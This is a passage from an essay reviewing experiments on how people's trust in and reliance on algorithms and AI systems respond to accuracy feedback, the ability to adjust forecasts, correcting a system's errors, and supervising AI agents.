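Not every experiment finds that trust changes with accuracy. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) detected no effect on trust when the accuracy of an image-detection system changed. Some participants in the study corrected the system by hand. The study had only about 150 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

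In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, people followed the model more after the screen than before it in all ten groups, including those who had read "95%" and then saw 80%. If people compared a system with what its makers promised, those who saw the lower figure would be expected to follow it less. Yin and colleagues think people mainly compared the model's score with their own, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the model. Every group saw the screen, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the rise. However, people who had read "90%" and then saw 55% did not follow the model significantly more, even if their own score was below 55%, so falling far short of the promised accuracy does seem to matter.

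If this is right, skilled people should trust the same model less than unskilled people do. The participants in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment were right on only 54% of the first 20 dates before they saw the advice, so almost any competent model would have impressed them. An experienced loan officer might see that a model is 80% accurate and feel no need for its help.

### Feedback after every case

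Yin and colleagues gave people a single summary of the system's accuracy, but most users of real systems learn about accuracy one case at a time, if at all. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, studied this kind of learning in two experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. People estimated, from 0% to 100%, how likely each of 12 couples was to want a second date. On a second pass, they saw an AI system's estimate for each couple and could revise their own. The first two couples were for practice. The AI system was right about 79% of the time on cases outside its training data.

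Ahn and colleagues gave half of the groups outcome feedback, telling them after each revised estimate what the couple had actually done. They also varied interpretability, the information groups received about how the AI system reached its estimates. Some groups got a global explanation (which factors mattered most to the system overall), some got a local one (which factors mattered for this couple), and some got none. The researchers measured trust by the weight of advice, which is really a measure of reliance.

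Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The four estimates for explanations ranged from about 0.09 to 0.15, and only one was statistically distinguishable from zero. Ahn and colleagues conclude that interpretability had no robust effect, but all four estimates were positive, so a small effect seems more likely than none. Feedback and explanations did not change each other's effects.

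The gains in accuracy were smaller. Feedback reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction could easily be due to chance. Explanations had no detectable effect on errors.

Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap between reliance and accuracy to extreme reactions. With feedback, the share of revisions that went past the AI system's estimate rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, gives an example of going past the estimate in its account of the study. A person who estimated 25% moves to 75% after seeing the AI system's estimate of 50%, which is a weight of advice of 2.

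Moving away from good advice is clearly harmful, but going past it is less clearly so, because in Ahn and colleagues' regression the benefit of advice peaks at a weight of about 2. The scoring probably explains this. A couple either had a second date or didn't, so the true answer was always 0% or 100%, and a bold guess in the right direction came closer to it than a cautious one. Feedback makes that obvious, so some of the rise in the weight of advice may come from people who had learned to guess boldly, whatever they thought of the AI system.

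### What happens after an error

Feedback on an imperfect system raised reliance in Ahn and colleagues' experiments, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that watching an algorithm perform made people less willing to use it. Ahn and colleagues' data help to reconcile the two findings. After people followed an AI estimate that was worse than their own, the weight of advice dropped on the next case in the feedback groups. It did not drop in the other groups, because they never found out that following the advice had hurt them. So seeing an error does make people rely on an algorithm less, but in these experiments seeing its successes had a larger effect.

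This doesn't fully explain the difference, since Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also saw the algorithm's successes. Revising a guess may be a smaller commitment than agreeing to use an algorithm at all. Errors also seem to affect trust more than successes do. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Yu and colleagues on a simulated production line, in which users' trust settled at a level that matched the system's accuracy, but each failure had a stronger effect than each success.

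Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, lowered the accuracy of advice partway through a task and then restored it. Their 131 participants sorted 216 pictures into two categories, either geometric shapes that followed hidden rules or photographs that might be AI-generated. They did this once alone and once with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 pictures. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 pictures, and went back to 90% for the last 72.

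People performed worse when the advice got worse and recovered when it improved. On a standard measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, they scored about 2.0 before the bad stretch, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 after it, compared with 0.95 when they worked alone. They evidently went on using the advice once it was good again. According to Peters and Scharlau, however, the trust people reported fell during the bad stretch and did not recover. If so, a bank that looked only at its officers' behaviour after a fault would wrongly conclude that their trust had recovered, while a questionnaire would show that it had not.

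The paper is inconsistent about trust, so that half of the finding needs checking. Its abstract reports that trust rose after the advice got worse, and the signs in the printed regression table match. A fall in trust is much more plausible, but the behavioural result is safer to rely on.

The first drop in accuracy, from 90% to 75%, had no clear effect on trust. At 75%, the system makes about six mistakes in 24 pictures, where people would have expected two or three, and they could easily put the difference down to bad luck. A change in trust appeared only after the blocks at 60% and 45%. Peters and Scharlau cite another possible reason for the delay, a 2024 finding by Wang and colleagues that errors in a row damage trust more than the same number of errors spread out.

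A small sample can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose a loan officer judges a model by its first ten recommendations. A model that is 80% accurate will get six or fewer right about one time in eight, and a model that is 60% accurate will get eight or more right about one time in six. Yin and colleagues found that participants gave considerable weight to a score from only 20 cases, and they warn that people may come to distrust an accurate model because it happened to start badly. Ahn and colleagues cite research in which first impressions of an AI system's performance strongly shaped later views of it. These findings don't show how much more an early error reduces trust than the same error made later. Measuring that would require an experiment that varies when identical errors occur.

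### Errors that people can spot for themselves

People can sometimes judge a system's accuracy without feedback, because they know at once whether they like a song it recommends, for example. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 30 people. Before each ten-second excerpt, a recommendation system predicted whether the listener would like it. Three systems were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, and the researchers never told the listeners which was which. The listeners trusted the 80% system most and the 20% system least. The differences appeared at the first trust rating, after ten songs, and did not change detectably after that.

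With only two possible predictions, a system that is right 20% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, because the listener can reverse its predictions. A system that is right 50% of the time gives no information. Cheung and colleagues fitted a learning model to the song ratings and found signs that listeners learned to reverse the 20% system's predictions, as they came to expect more from songs it predicted they would dislike. They still trusted it less than the 50% system. Trust seems to have followed how often the system was right, even where that differed from how informative it was.

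A "dislike" prediction also lowered people's ratings by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale for songs they had earlier said they liked, and a "like" prediction raised ratings by about 0.5 points for songs they had disliked. If a system shifts people's judgement towards its own prediction, it will look more accurate than it is. This probably matters more for taste than for loans, where the prediction can be checked against whether the borrower repays.

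Job applications fall in between, because a recruiter can compare a system's assessment with the applicant's record but won't quickly learn who would have done well. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a clerical job in insurance and finance. Participants saw each CV with an algorithm's suitability score, from 0% to 100%. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Accuracy meant agreement with a small panel of psychology students who had judged the applications beforehand. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of the factors behind each score.

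People partly noticed the errors. Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by 27 points when it was inaccurate and by 15 when it was accurate. Trust was 2.53 out of 5 after inaccurate scores and 2.97 after accurate ones. But when people rated the algorithm's accuracy after each set of three, the averages were 2.51 for inaccurate scores and 2.72 for accurate ones, a small difference for such large errors. The bar charts left trust about the same, but people who saw them stayed closer to the wrong scores.

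Hunsicker and colleagues also asked participants after each applicant whether the algorithm's score was what they had expected. Statistically, the answers accounted for all of the effect of accuracy on trust, but less than half of its effect on the ratings. The researchers suggest that the score itself acted as an anchor, so that a low score pulled ratings down even when people found it surprising. The result for trust is weaker than it sounds, because people answered the questions about expectation and trust together, and someone who distrusts a score may call it unexpected for that reason. The researchers also acknowledge that they moved expectation to the centre of their analysis after registering a different plan.

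### When there is nothing to check against

According to Ahn and colleagues, Lu and Yin found in 2021 that when people get no feedback and don't know enough to judge a case, they judge a model by how often it agrees with them. This works if they are good at the task, but otherwise they will trust a model that shares their mistakes and distrust one that could correct them. For example, a loan officer who is too harsh on applicants with recent job changes would find an equally harsh model reassuring.

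People who get no feedback may also assume that an answer is right if nothing seems wrong with it. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes an experiment in which non-experts checked a system's data labels. They often accepted wrong labels, so they thought the system was more accurate than it was. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment also lacked feedback, which made the consistently unhelpful assistant seem better than it was.

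Lending has several of these problems. Feedback is slow and one-sided, and a loan officer may see too few defaults to tell a good model from a mediocre one. The speed-dating experiments studied people who could see a score, which few loan officers can.

### Does trust always follow perceived accuracy?

The last column of Rechkemmer and Yin's results casts doubt on the second step, from perceived accuracy to trust. Each of the model's predictions came with a confidence score, between 0.5 and 0.8 for some participants and between 0.8 and 1 for others. Higher confidence scores raised perceived accuracy more than a better observed record did (0.56 against 0.45), but they had no clear effect on reported trust, agreement or switching.

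The first of Rechkemmer and Yin's two explanations is anchoring. People had just read the model's confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and then had to rate how likely the prediction was to be correct on the same scale. They may have stayed close to the number they had read without changing their minds about the model. If so, perceived accuracy hardly changed, and we wouldn't expect trust to change in response.

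The second possible explanation is that people follow advice once their belief in it passes some threshold. Someone who needs to be 60% sure will follow a prediction whether they think it has a 65% or a 72% chance of being right. Perceived accuracy would then have changed without crossing the threshold, so behaviour would have stayed the same. This would explain the switch rates better than the trust ratings, because people rated their trust on a ten-point scale, which could show small differences.

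Researchers could help tell these explanations apart by asking people at the end how many of the 40 predictions they thought were right, because people could not simply copy a confidence score. If confidence still raised the estimate but left trust unchanged, trust would depend on more than how often people think the system is right.

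## Does power to change a recommendation make people trust it or only use it?

Unlike the speed-dating experiments, some studies keep the model the same and vary how much people may change its forecasts. In these studies, people chose a model much more often when they could change its recommendations, even slightly. Whether they also trusted the model more is far less clear, because most of these experiments recorded what people chose and measured trust only briefly or not at all.

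### Choosing a model that can be adjusted

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students among everyone who took a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, and a statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Everyone read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $5, depending on how accurate their official forecasts were, and most had to decide in advance whether those would be the model's or their own.

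Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. One group couldn't change them at all, a second could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could change 10 of the 20 by any amount. A fourth group didn't choose whether to use the model. They saw all of its forecasts and could rely on them as much or as little as they liked.

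Only 32% of the people who couldn't change the model's forecasts chose to use them, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of them. Everyone had read the same description of the model and chose before making any forecasts or seeing any results, so the difference can't come from what they had seen of its accuracy.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control over a model's forecasts people need before they will choose to use it. When they couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, and the small differences between these three figures could easily be due to chance. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles on average, less than they were allowed. This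 surprised Dietvorst and colleagues, since people allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5, and one would expect people with a tighter limit to use all of it. They concluded that people want some control over the forecast and don't much mind how little they get, but added that a limit of 1 percentile, or of 20, might have given a different result.

The effect also appears with human forecasts. Another experiment offered 2,014 people forecasts from either an algorithm or an earlier participant with no special expertise. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm's from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the human's from 21% to 41%.

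*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiment with a different task and a plan registered in advance. The 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Average demand was 190 bikes, and participants read that the model was off by 80 on average. Some had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, some could shift them by up to 50 bikes, and some could use them freely. About half of the participants also saw curves showing how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the model's prediction.

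Among people who could shift the predictions, 73.9% (65 of 88) chose the model over their own forecasts, compared with 51.1% (47 of 92) of those who couldn't. This comparison leaves out 100 of the 280 participants, who never had to make that choice because they could follow the model on one case and ignore it on the next.

| Experiment | Chose the fixed model | Chose the adjustable model |
|---|---|---|
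| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (10 of 20 forecasts) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | 47% | 71%, 71%, 68% (by up to 10, 5, 2 percentiles) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, algorithm or human | 46% | 69% (by up to 5 percentiles) |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% (by up to 50 bikes) |

The laboratory experiment probably overstates the effect. It found a gain of more than 40 percentage points, but the gain was about 23 points in each of the other three experiments. That is still large for such a small concession, and it is fairly believable because two research teams found similar gains on two tasks. But the replication doesn't confirm that a tiny adjustment is enough, because Bohlen and colleagues allowed changes of 50 bikes when the model's typical error was 80, which leaves a lot of room to correct it.

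Showing people the model's logic had no clear effect. Of those who saw the curves, 63.9% chose the model, against 60.2% of those who didn't. With only 180 people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +18 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit. (The interval for adjustability runs from about 9 to 37 points.) Bohlen and colleagues note that people saw the curves before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them. So the experiment shows that adjustability works better than a single look at some curves, but a more engaging explanation might do more.

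### Control over how the model works

These experiments all gave people outcome control. Another paper titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) compared it with process control, using participants from two online platforms. People with process control could choose the training algorithm or change the model's inputs.

In Cheng and Chouldechova's study, choosing the training algorithm made people less averse to the model, but changing the inputs did not. People with both outcome control and process control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one of them. This fits the earlier finding that people want some control but are not very sensitive to how much they get. However, the study only partly replicated the original outcome-control result, and Cheng and Chouldechova note that such findings are hard to reproduce. The successful replication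 with bike rentals came two years later.

Another experiment found that a say over the inputs has little effect on reliance. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024), 216 people in Britain made medical diagnoses and predicted football results, first alone and then with a model's advice. About half could choose who selected the facts that the model used: an algorithm, human experts, or both together. Most preferred both together, but involving experts didn't increase reliance. In the other half, where the researchers assigned the method at random, people relied on the advice equally whichever method had produced it. The people who could choose relied on it no more than those who couldn't.

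Choosing a training algorithm raises use, but changing inputs doesn't. Kornowicz and Thommes suggest that control over inputs doesn't change how the information is processed, which may be what people care about. Alternatively, people may pick the algorithm they think is best and then expect it to be more accurate. They may be partly right, since according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people don't always select the best forecasting model but are often good at avoiding the worst ones. In this second explanation, process control raises use by raising perceived accuracy, as the accuracy account predicts. The explanation is incomplete, though, because someone who removes an irrelevant input should also expect a better model.

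### Vending machines in Tokyo

Online participants have little at stake and no habits to give up. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports a field experiment at a company that operates drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week, an algorithm used sales data to recommend which products to stock in each machine. For some recommendations, it also used the workers' forecasts, which gave them a form of process control.

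HKUST, Kawaguchi's university in Hong Kong, reports that the algorithm raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers did not follow it (HKUST, 2023). Including their forecasts made them slightly more willing to follow it. The workers had incentives to increase sales, but they gave the extra work as their main reason for ignoring the advice (HKUST, 2022). They could object to extra work without distrusting the algorithm or feeling that they had lost control.

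The slight rise in compliance is also hard to interpret, because including a worker's forecast changes the recommendation. Suppose a worker expects canned coffee to sell well and the algorithm would have replaced it with tea. With the worker's forecast included, the algorithm may keep the coffee, and the worker then follows the recommendation by doing what they had already planned. Some of the extra compliance could therefore come from recommendations that are closer to workers' own plans. The forecasts might also contain local knowledge that improves the recommendations, which would give workers good reason to follow them more.

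One result fits the agency account better. Including workers' forecasts had a larger effect on those with a higher degree of delegation, who were presumably used to making more decisions themselves. But Kawaguchi did not assign delegation at random, so these workers may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. They were also less likely to follow the algorithm in the first place, which left more room for an increase.

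### Does choosing a model mean trusting it?

Somebody who rejects a fixed model but accepts an adjustable one doesn't necessarily trust the adjustable one more. They may think better of it, but they may also expect to repair its errors, or value having a say even if it doesn't improve the forecasts.

Being able to correct a model's errors can change whether people choose it without changing how much they trust it. Suppose someone expects their own forecasts to be off by 17 percentiles on average and the model's by 17.5. They will reject the model if they can't adjust it, but choose it if they can and expect that to reduce the error to 16.5. In both cases, they think the model itself is off by 17.5. Someone who values having a say may also accept the model without trusting it more, because they find it more pleasant to make forecasts this way. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source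 of Algorithmic Aversion*, makes a related distinction between believing that an algorithm is less able and disliking having to choose one. Participants in that experiment did not systematically favour answers labelled as human when they evaluated answers to economic questions. People can evidently judge an algorithm's work without aversion, so refusing to choose an algorithm isn't enough to show a low opinion of it.

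Mayer and colleagues define trust as holding even without control, so by their definition people who accept the model only when they can adjust it don't fully trust it. Accepting a model that one cannot change is the choice closest to trust in this sense.

In the most direct test, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in their first two experiments to rate their confidence in the model from 1 to 5 and to estimate its average error after making their forecasts. The answers did not differ notably between the groups, even though the option to adjust the model's forecasts more than doubled the share of people who chose it in the laboratory. This is the best evidence that adjustability increases use without increasing trust.

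This evidence has some weaknesses. A single five-point question could miss a small change. All the participants had read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles, so their estimates of its error may mostly reflect what they remembered. They had also made 20 forecasts of their own before answering, which might have erased a difference that existed when they chose. Still, a rise in trust large enough to explain a jump from 32% to 76% should have shown up in the answers.

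The adjustable model was about equally attractive whether people could change its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles or up to 10. If they had chosen it because they expected to correct it, the 2-percentile limit should have been much less attractive. Changes of 2 percentiles could at most reduce an average error of 17.5 to 15.5, and only if every correction went in the right direction. This wouldn't have increased the payment for someone whose forecasts had that typical error. The online experiment paid 50 cents for an average error of up to 5 percentiles and 10 cents less for each further 5, so errors of 17.5 and 15.5 both paid 20 cents.

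People may not have worked this out, and a few would have been close enough to a threshold to gain 10 cents. They may also have thought they could catch the occasional absurd forecast, without considering how little a 2-percentile change would improve it. Repair is more plausible for the bike rentals, where the limit was generous and some people did improve on the model. Of the 280 participants, 68 had a lower error than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions.

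Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment helps to separate the value of correcting a model's forecasts from the value of having a say. They assigned 818 people to a way of forecasting instead of letting them choose. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could use them freely. After making ten forecasts, but before learning how well they had done, people rated their satisfaction with their way of forecasting and their confidence that it had performed well.

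People who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied, by a little over half a standard deviation as implied by the printed test results, whether or not their adjustments were limited. The corresponding differences in confidence were only about 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, and either could be due to chance. If people had thought their adjustments were correcting the model's errors, they should have been noticeably more confident in the result. They seem to have liked the process better without believing it worked much better, as one would expect if they valued having a say.

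That is suggestive, but satisfaction is not the same as a sense of agency, and nobody asked participants whether they felt in control. The people who couldn't change the model's forecasts only looked at them, one for each of ten students, and made none of their own. They may have been less satisfied because they had nothing to do, rather than because they had no say in the decision. Researchers can test the value of having a say more directly by giving people controls that have no effect on the result.

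The third experiment also provides the main evidence that being able to adjust a model does raise trust in it. After learning how far off their ten forecasts had been, people chose how to make ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Using the forecasts unchanged means giving up control, so this choice resembles trust much more than the choices in the first two experiments do. At the end, people who had been able to adjust the model also had more confidence in it relative to themselves, and judged its errors more favorably relative to their own.

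The groups differed in more than their power over the model. People who had to use its forecasts unchanged had made none themselves, so they had learned nothing about their own ability. The others had seen how far off their adjusted forecasts were, and some must have noticed that they had done worse than the model's advertised 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this lack of feedback may have contributed to the first group's preference for their own judgement. The ratings compared the model with oneself, so they would favour the model more if people merely became less sure of themselves. Adjusting a model might well make people respect it, but the ratings in this experiment may have been higher only because people had learned that forecasting is hard.

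Even how much advice people use is an uncertain sign of trust when they are free to change that advice. In *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2021) had people forecast stock prices after seeing an algorithm's forecast, and participants were completely free to choose the final number. On average, they did not rely significantly more on a high-performing algorithm than on a low-performing one. Yin and colleagues' participants had the same freedom, but they followed the more accurate model more once they had seen its score. People who are free to adjust a recommendation can therefore respond to accuracy, but they don't always do so.

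The other studies of control can't show whether trust rises. Bohlen and colleagues recorded only choices and errors, Kornowicz and Thommes measured reliance, and the vending-machine experiment measured whether workers followed the advice. A better test would tell participants whether they can adjust the model and then, before they choose, ask how much they trust it. Participants would also estimate the average error of the model's forecasts, of their own, and of the model's forecasts after they had adjusted them. If being able to adjust the model lowered the error they expected from the model itself, they would be thinking better of it. If it lowered only the error they expected from the adjusted forecasts, they would be counting on their own corrections. If participants chose the model more often while their trust and all three estimates stayed the same, the most likely reason would be that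 they wanted a say.

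## When does working with a system lower trust in it?

People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust, and being able to adjust them doesn't seem to lower trust. Correcting a system's mistakes by hand may lower trust, because people then spend most of their effort on the cases the system got wrong. In one experiment, people who corrected the mistakes trusted the system less than people who only pointed them out.

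### Redrawing boxes around faces

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan reported that experiment in 2020, in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. Their 153 participants viewed three rounds of 30 photographs, with boxes around the faces that an AI system had supposedly detected. The researchers had in fact drawn the boxes, and they put errors into 18 of the 90 photographs, such as a face without a box. About half of the participants only marked each photograph as right or wrong. The rest also fixed the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and were told that the system would learn from this feedback between rounds. The system did not learn, but a 45-second pause between rounds made it appear to update.

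People who fixed the errors gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01) and trusted it less (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01). F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if fixing errors had no effect. The gap in trust was a little under half a standard deviation. Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the system more if it improved after their corrections, but found no sign of this when they compared systems whose accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

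This result is hard to explain with the agency account, since the people who did more of the work trusted the system less. It fits the accuracy account better, because those people also thought the system was less accurate. But the trust score was the average of three statements, two of which were about how well the system performs, so the score partly measures the same thing as the accuracy estimate.

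Another problem was that the people who fixed errors were also the only ones who expected the system to learn, so they may have reacted to either the fixing or the expectation. The same researchers separated the two in 2026, in the first experiment of *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. In it, 107 people checked a face detector that was always 80% accurate. Some only marked errors, and others redrew the boxes. In each group, some read that the system was learning from them, and others read that their answers would go to the researchers.

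| Measure | Redrawing boxes, against only marking errors | Reading that the system was learning, against not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Not significant: F(1,103) = 3.71, p = 0.050 | Not significant: F(1,103) = 0.17, p = 0.676 |
| Perceived change over the three rounds | More negative: F(1,103) = 3.95, p < 0.05 | Not significant |
| Trust | Not significant | Not significant |

Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that correcting the system lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. This finding comes from the 2020 experiment. In the 2026 experiment, neither effect was significant, and the system's accuracy never changed.

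Redrawing boxes had one significant effect, on perceived change, but it was hardly stronger than the non-significant effect on estimated accuracy. The F of 3.95 for perceived change corresponds to a p just under 0.05, and the F of 3.71 for estimated accuracy to a p of about 0.057 (slightly more than the printed 0.050). In the 2020 experiment, correcting had no significant effect on perceived change, and no effect was significant in both experiments.

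The two experiments also share data, because Honeycutt and colleagues took two of their four groups from the 2020 experiment and recruited new people only for the other two. An experiment with 107 people would miss an effect on trust as large as the earlier one about one time in three, so the new result doesn't refute the old one. It doesn't confirm it either, and the earlier result still hasn't been independently replicated.

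Reading that the system was learning made no detectable difference, which suggests that any loss of trust came from the act of correcting. But the test is weak because the people who read this only partly believed it. On average, they rated the statement that the system correctly used their feedback at 4.71 out of 7.

### Choosing words in a text

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used short passages from textbooks. A system classified each passage as history or computer science and listed the five words that had counted most towards its answer. It was right about 80% of the time in each of three rounds of 15 passages. One group reviewed the system's answers with no suggestion that it would learn from their reviews. A second group corrected its classifications and rated how relevant its five words were, and a third also replaced those words with their own choices. The second and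 third groups were told, again falsely, that the system would learn from their feedback.

Honeycutt and colleagues ran this first with 144 online workers and then with 94 computing students. More feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy in either experiment:

| Measure | 144 online workers | 94 students |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | F(2,141) = 0.846, p = 0.431 | F(2,101) = 1.509, p = 0.226 |
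| Estimated accuracy | F(2,137) = 0.951, p = 0.389 | F(2,91) = 0.871, p = 0.422 |

(The second number in brackets depends on how many people the test included. For the students' trust, it implies 104 people, so that test apparently included ten students whom the researchers had excluded for inaccurate answers.) A modest loss of trust could easily go undetected in groups of 30 to 50 people, but nothing in these results suggests one.

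Although neither system changed, everyone who checked faces, including those who only marked errors, tended to think the system was getting worse, while everyone who checked passages tended to think it was getting better. The students saw the groups of passages in different orders, so the rise in their estimates wasn't just due to easier passages at the end.

### Memorable errors, or opinions instead of repairs?

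Honeycutt and colleagues attributed the 2020 result to error salience, the idea that people remember errors when they have to handle them. Suppose someone needs 5 seconds to approve a correct photograph and 20 seconds to fix a wrong one. With 72 correct photographs and 18 wrong ones, they spend six minutes on each kind. The system is wrong on a fifth of the photographs, but its errors take up half of the person's time. The researchers also acknowledged that people may just have found correcting the system annoying.

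After the text experiments, they added that giving an opinion differs from fixing a mistake. A face is either in the picture or not, but people can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history. People might therefore feel that choosing words teaches the system to think as they do, and they may enjoy that more than correcting its mistakes.

Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within a single experiment. The text system, unlike the face detector, also showed some of its reasoning. Error salience alone could explain the text results. People who chose their own words could do so for every passage, including those the system had classified correctly, so their extra work was not concentrated on its errors. Having people redraw the boxes on every photograph, right or wrong, could test this explanation. The loss of trust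 should shrink if memorable errors cause it, but remain if the cause is that people are making repairs rather than giving opinions.

An older pair of experiments does not fit the distinction between opinions and repairs well. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) had 180 people review a model that sorted emails into hockey and baseball and got 15 of 20 right. Some participants gave it no feedback, some confirmed or corrected its answers, and some named three words it should look for. Both kinds of feedback raised trust (F(2,172) = 4.27, p = 0.015). Yet an email's topic is hardly a matter of opinion, so people who corrected the answers were fixing mistakes.

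In the second experiment, 180 other people reviewed a more accurate model, which got 18 of 20 emails right. Among people who saw no explanation from the model, those who named words trusted it less than those who gave no feedback. Trust can therefore be lower when people give an opinion, even though it can be higher when they make a repair.

Error salience is a somewhat better explanation. Everyone in these experiments also told the researchers what each email was really about, so even those who gave the model no feedback had to notice its errors. Correcting an answer took little extra work and probably didn't make the errors much more memorable. That explains why trust didn't fall, but not why it rose.

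Trust may have risen because people expected a better model. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would take in their feedback after the 20 emails, then asked whether they would trust it to sort their boss's emails. With the weaker model, 76% of those who named words expected it to improve, compared with 59% of those who corrected answers and 47% of those who gave no feedback. Naming words also raised trust while lowering perceived accuracy, which is hard to explain if trust simply follows perceived accuracy. People may have thought poorly of the current model but had hopes for the next version. Honeycutt and colleagues' participants rated their trust after three rounds, so they had already seen what their corrections achieved. Disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because in 2020 correcting seemed to lower trust even when the system improved.

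A larger experiment, on content moderation, also found that taking part raised trust. In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) showed 676 people posts that a system had or had not flagged as hate speech or as expressing suicidal thoughts. People trusted the system more when they could give it feedback, which the researchers attribute to a stronger sense of agency. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*, people who added their own terms to the system's word list trusted it as much as a human editor. What counts as hate speech is partly a matter of judgement, so this result fits the idea that opinions help. But it fits error salience equally well, because adding words to a list also spares people from repairing one error after another.

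He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had people work through a system's errors, hoping they would learn when to follow its advice. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was right on 8 of 10 reviews both before and after an exercise. In the exercise, most of them "debugged" eight further reviews by judging whether the advice was right, correcting the words the system had highlighted, and then seeing what they had missed. Afterwards, their switch rate fell from 34% to 28% and their accuracy from 67% to 63%. Their reported trust fell slightly, but not significantly.

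A control group judged the same eight reviews without the corrections or the feedback, and He and colleagues found no significant difference between its changes in reliance and those of the other groups. Tiredness could therefore explain the drop. The advice was also wrong on four of the eight reviews in the exercise. Someone who has just seen that many errors has good reason to rely on the system less, whether or not handling the errors made them more memorable.

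### Agents that act for the user

An AI agent can act on its own recommendations, such as by booking a flight or sending an email, and the user can take part by changing its plan or approving its steps. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of involvement with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment, an alarm and a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some people could add, delete, split or rewrite the steps of the plan, and some could approve, correct or replace each action. Others could do both or neither. Three of the agent's six plans contained a flaw.

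The researchers also measured calibrated trust. They asked people whether they trusted each plan and counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| What the user could change | Calibrated trust in the plan | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Tasks carried out correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 3.8 | 54% |
| The actions | 50% | 3.8 | 53% |
| The plan | 50% | 3.6 | 47% |
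| The plan and the actions | 50% | 3.7 | 56% |

Neither form of involvement had a significant effect on reported trust, which averaged 3.5 out of 5. Involvement didn't improve calibrated trust either. About 50% of people had calibrated trust overall, but the share was at least 75% in every group when the agent's plan was sound and below 30% in every group when it was flawed, because most people trusted flawed plans too. The plans were tidy and plausible, and editing them didn't help people see what was wrong.

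For the alarm, editing lowered calibrated trust, which was 80% and 90% in the two groups that could edit the plan and 94% and 97% in the groups that couldn't. The agent's plan had been perfect, but some people spoiled it with their edits. Those who still trusted it counted as miscalibrated, so the lower figures probably reflect misplaced trust in people's own edits more than suspicion of the agent.

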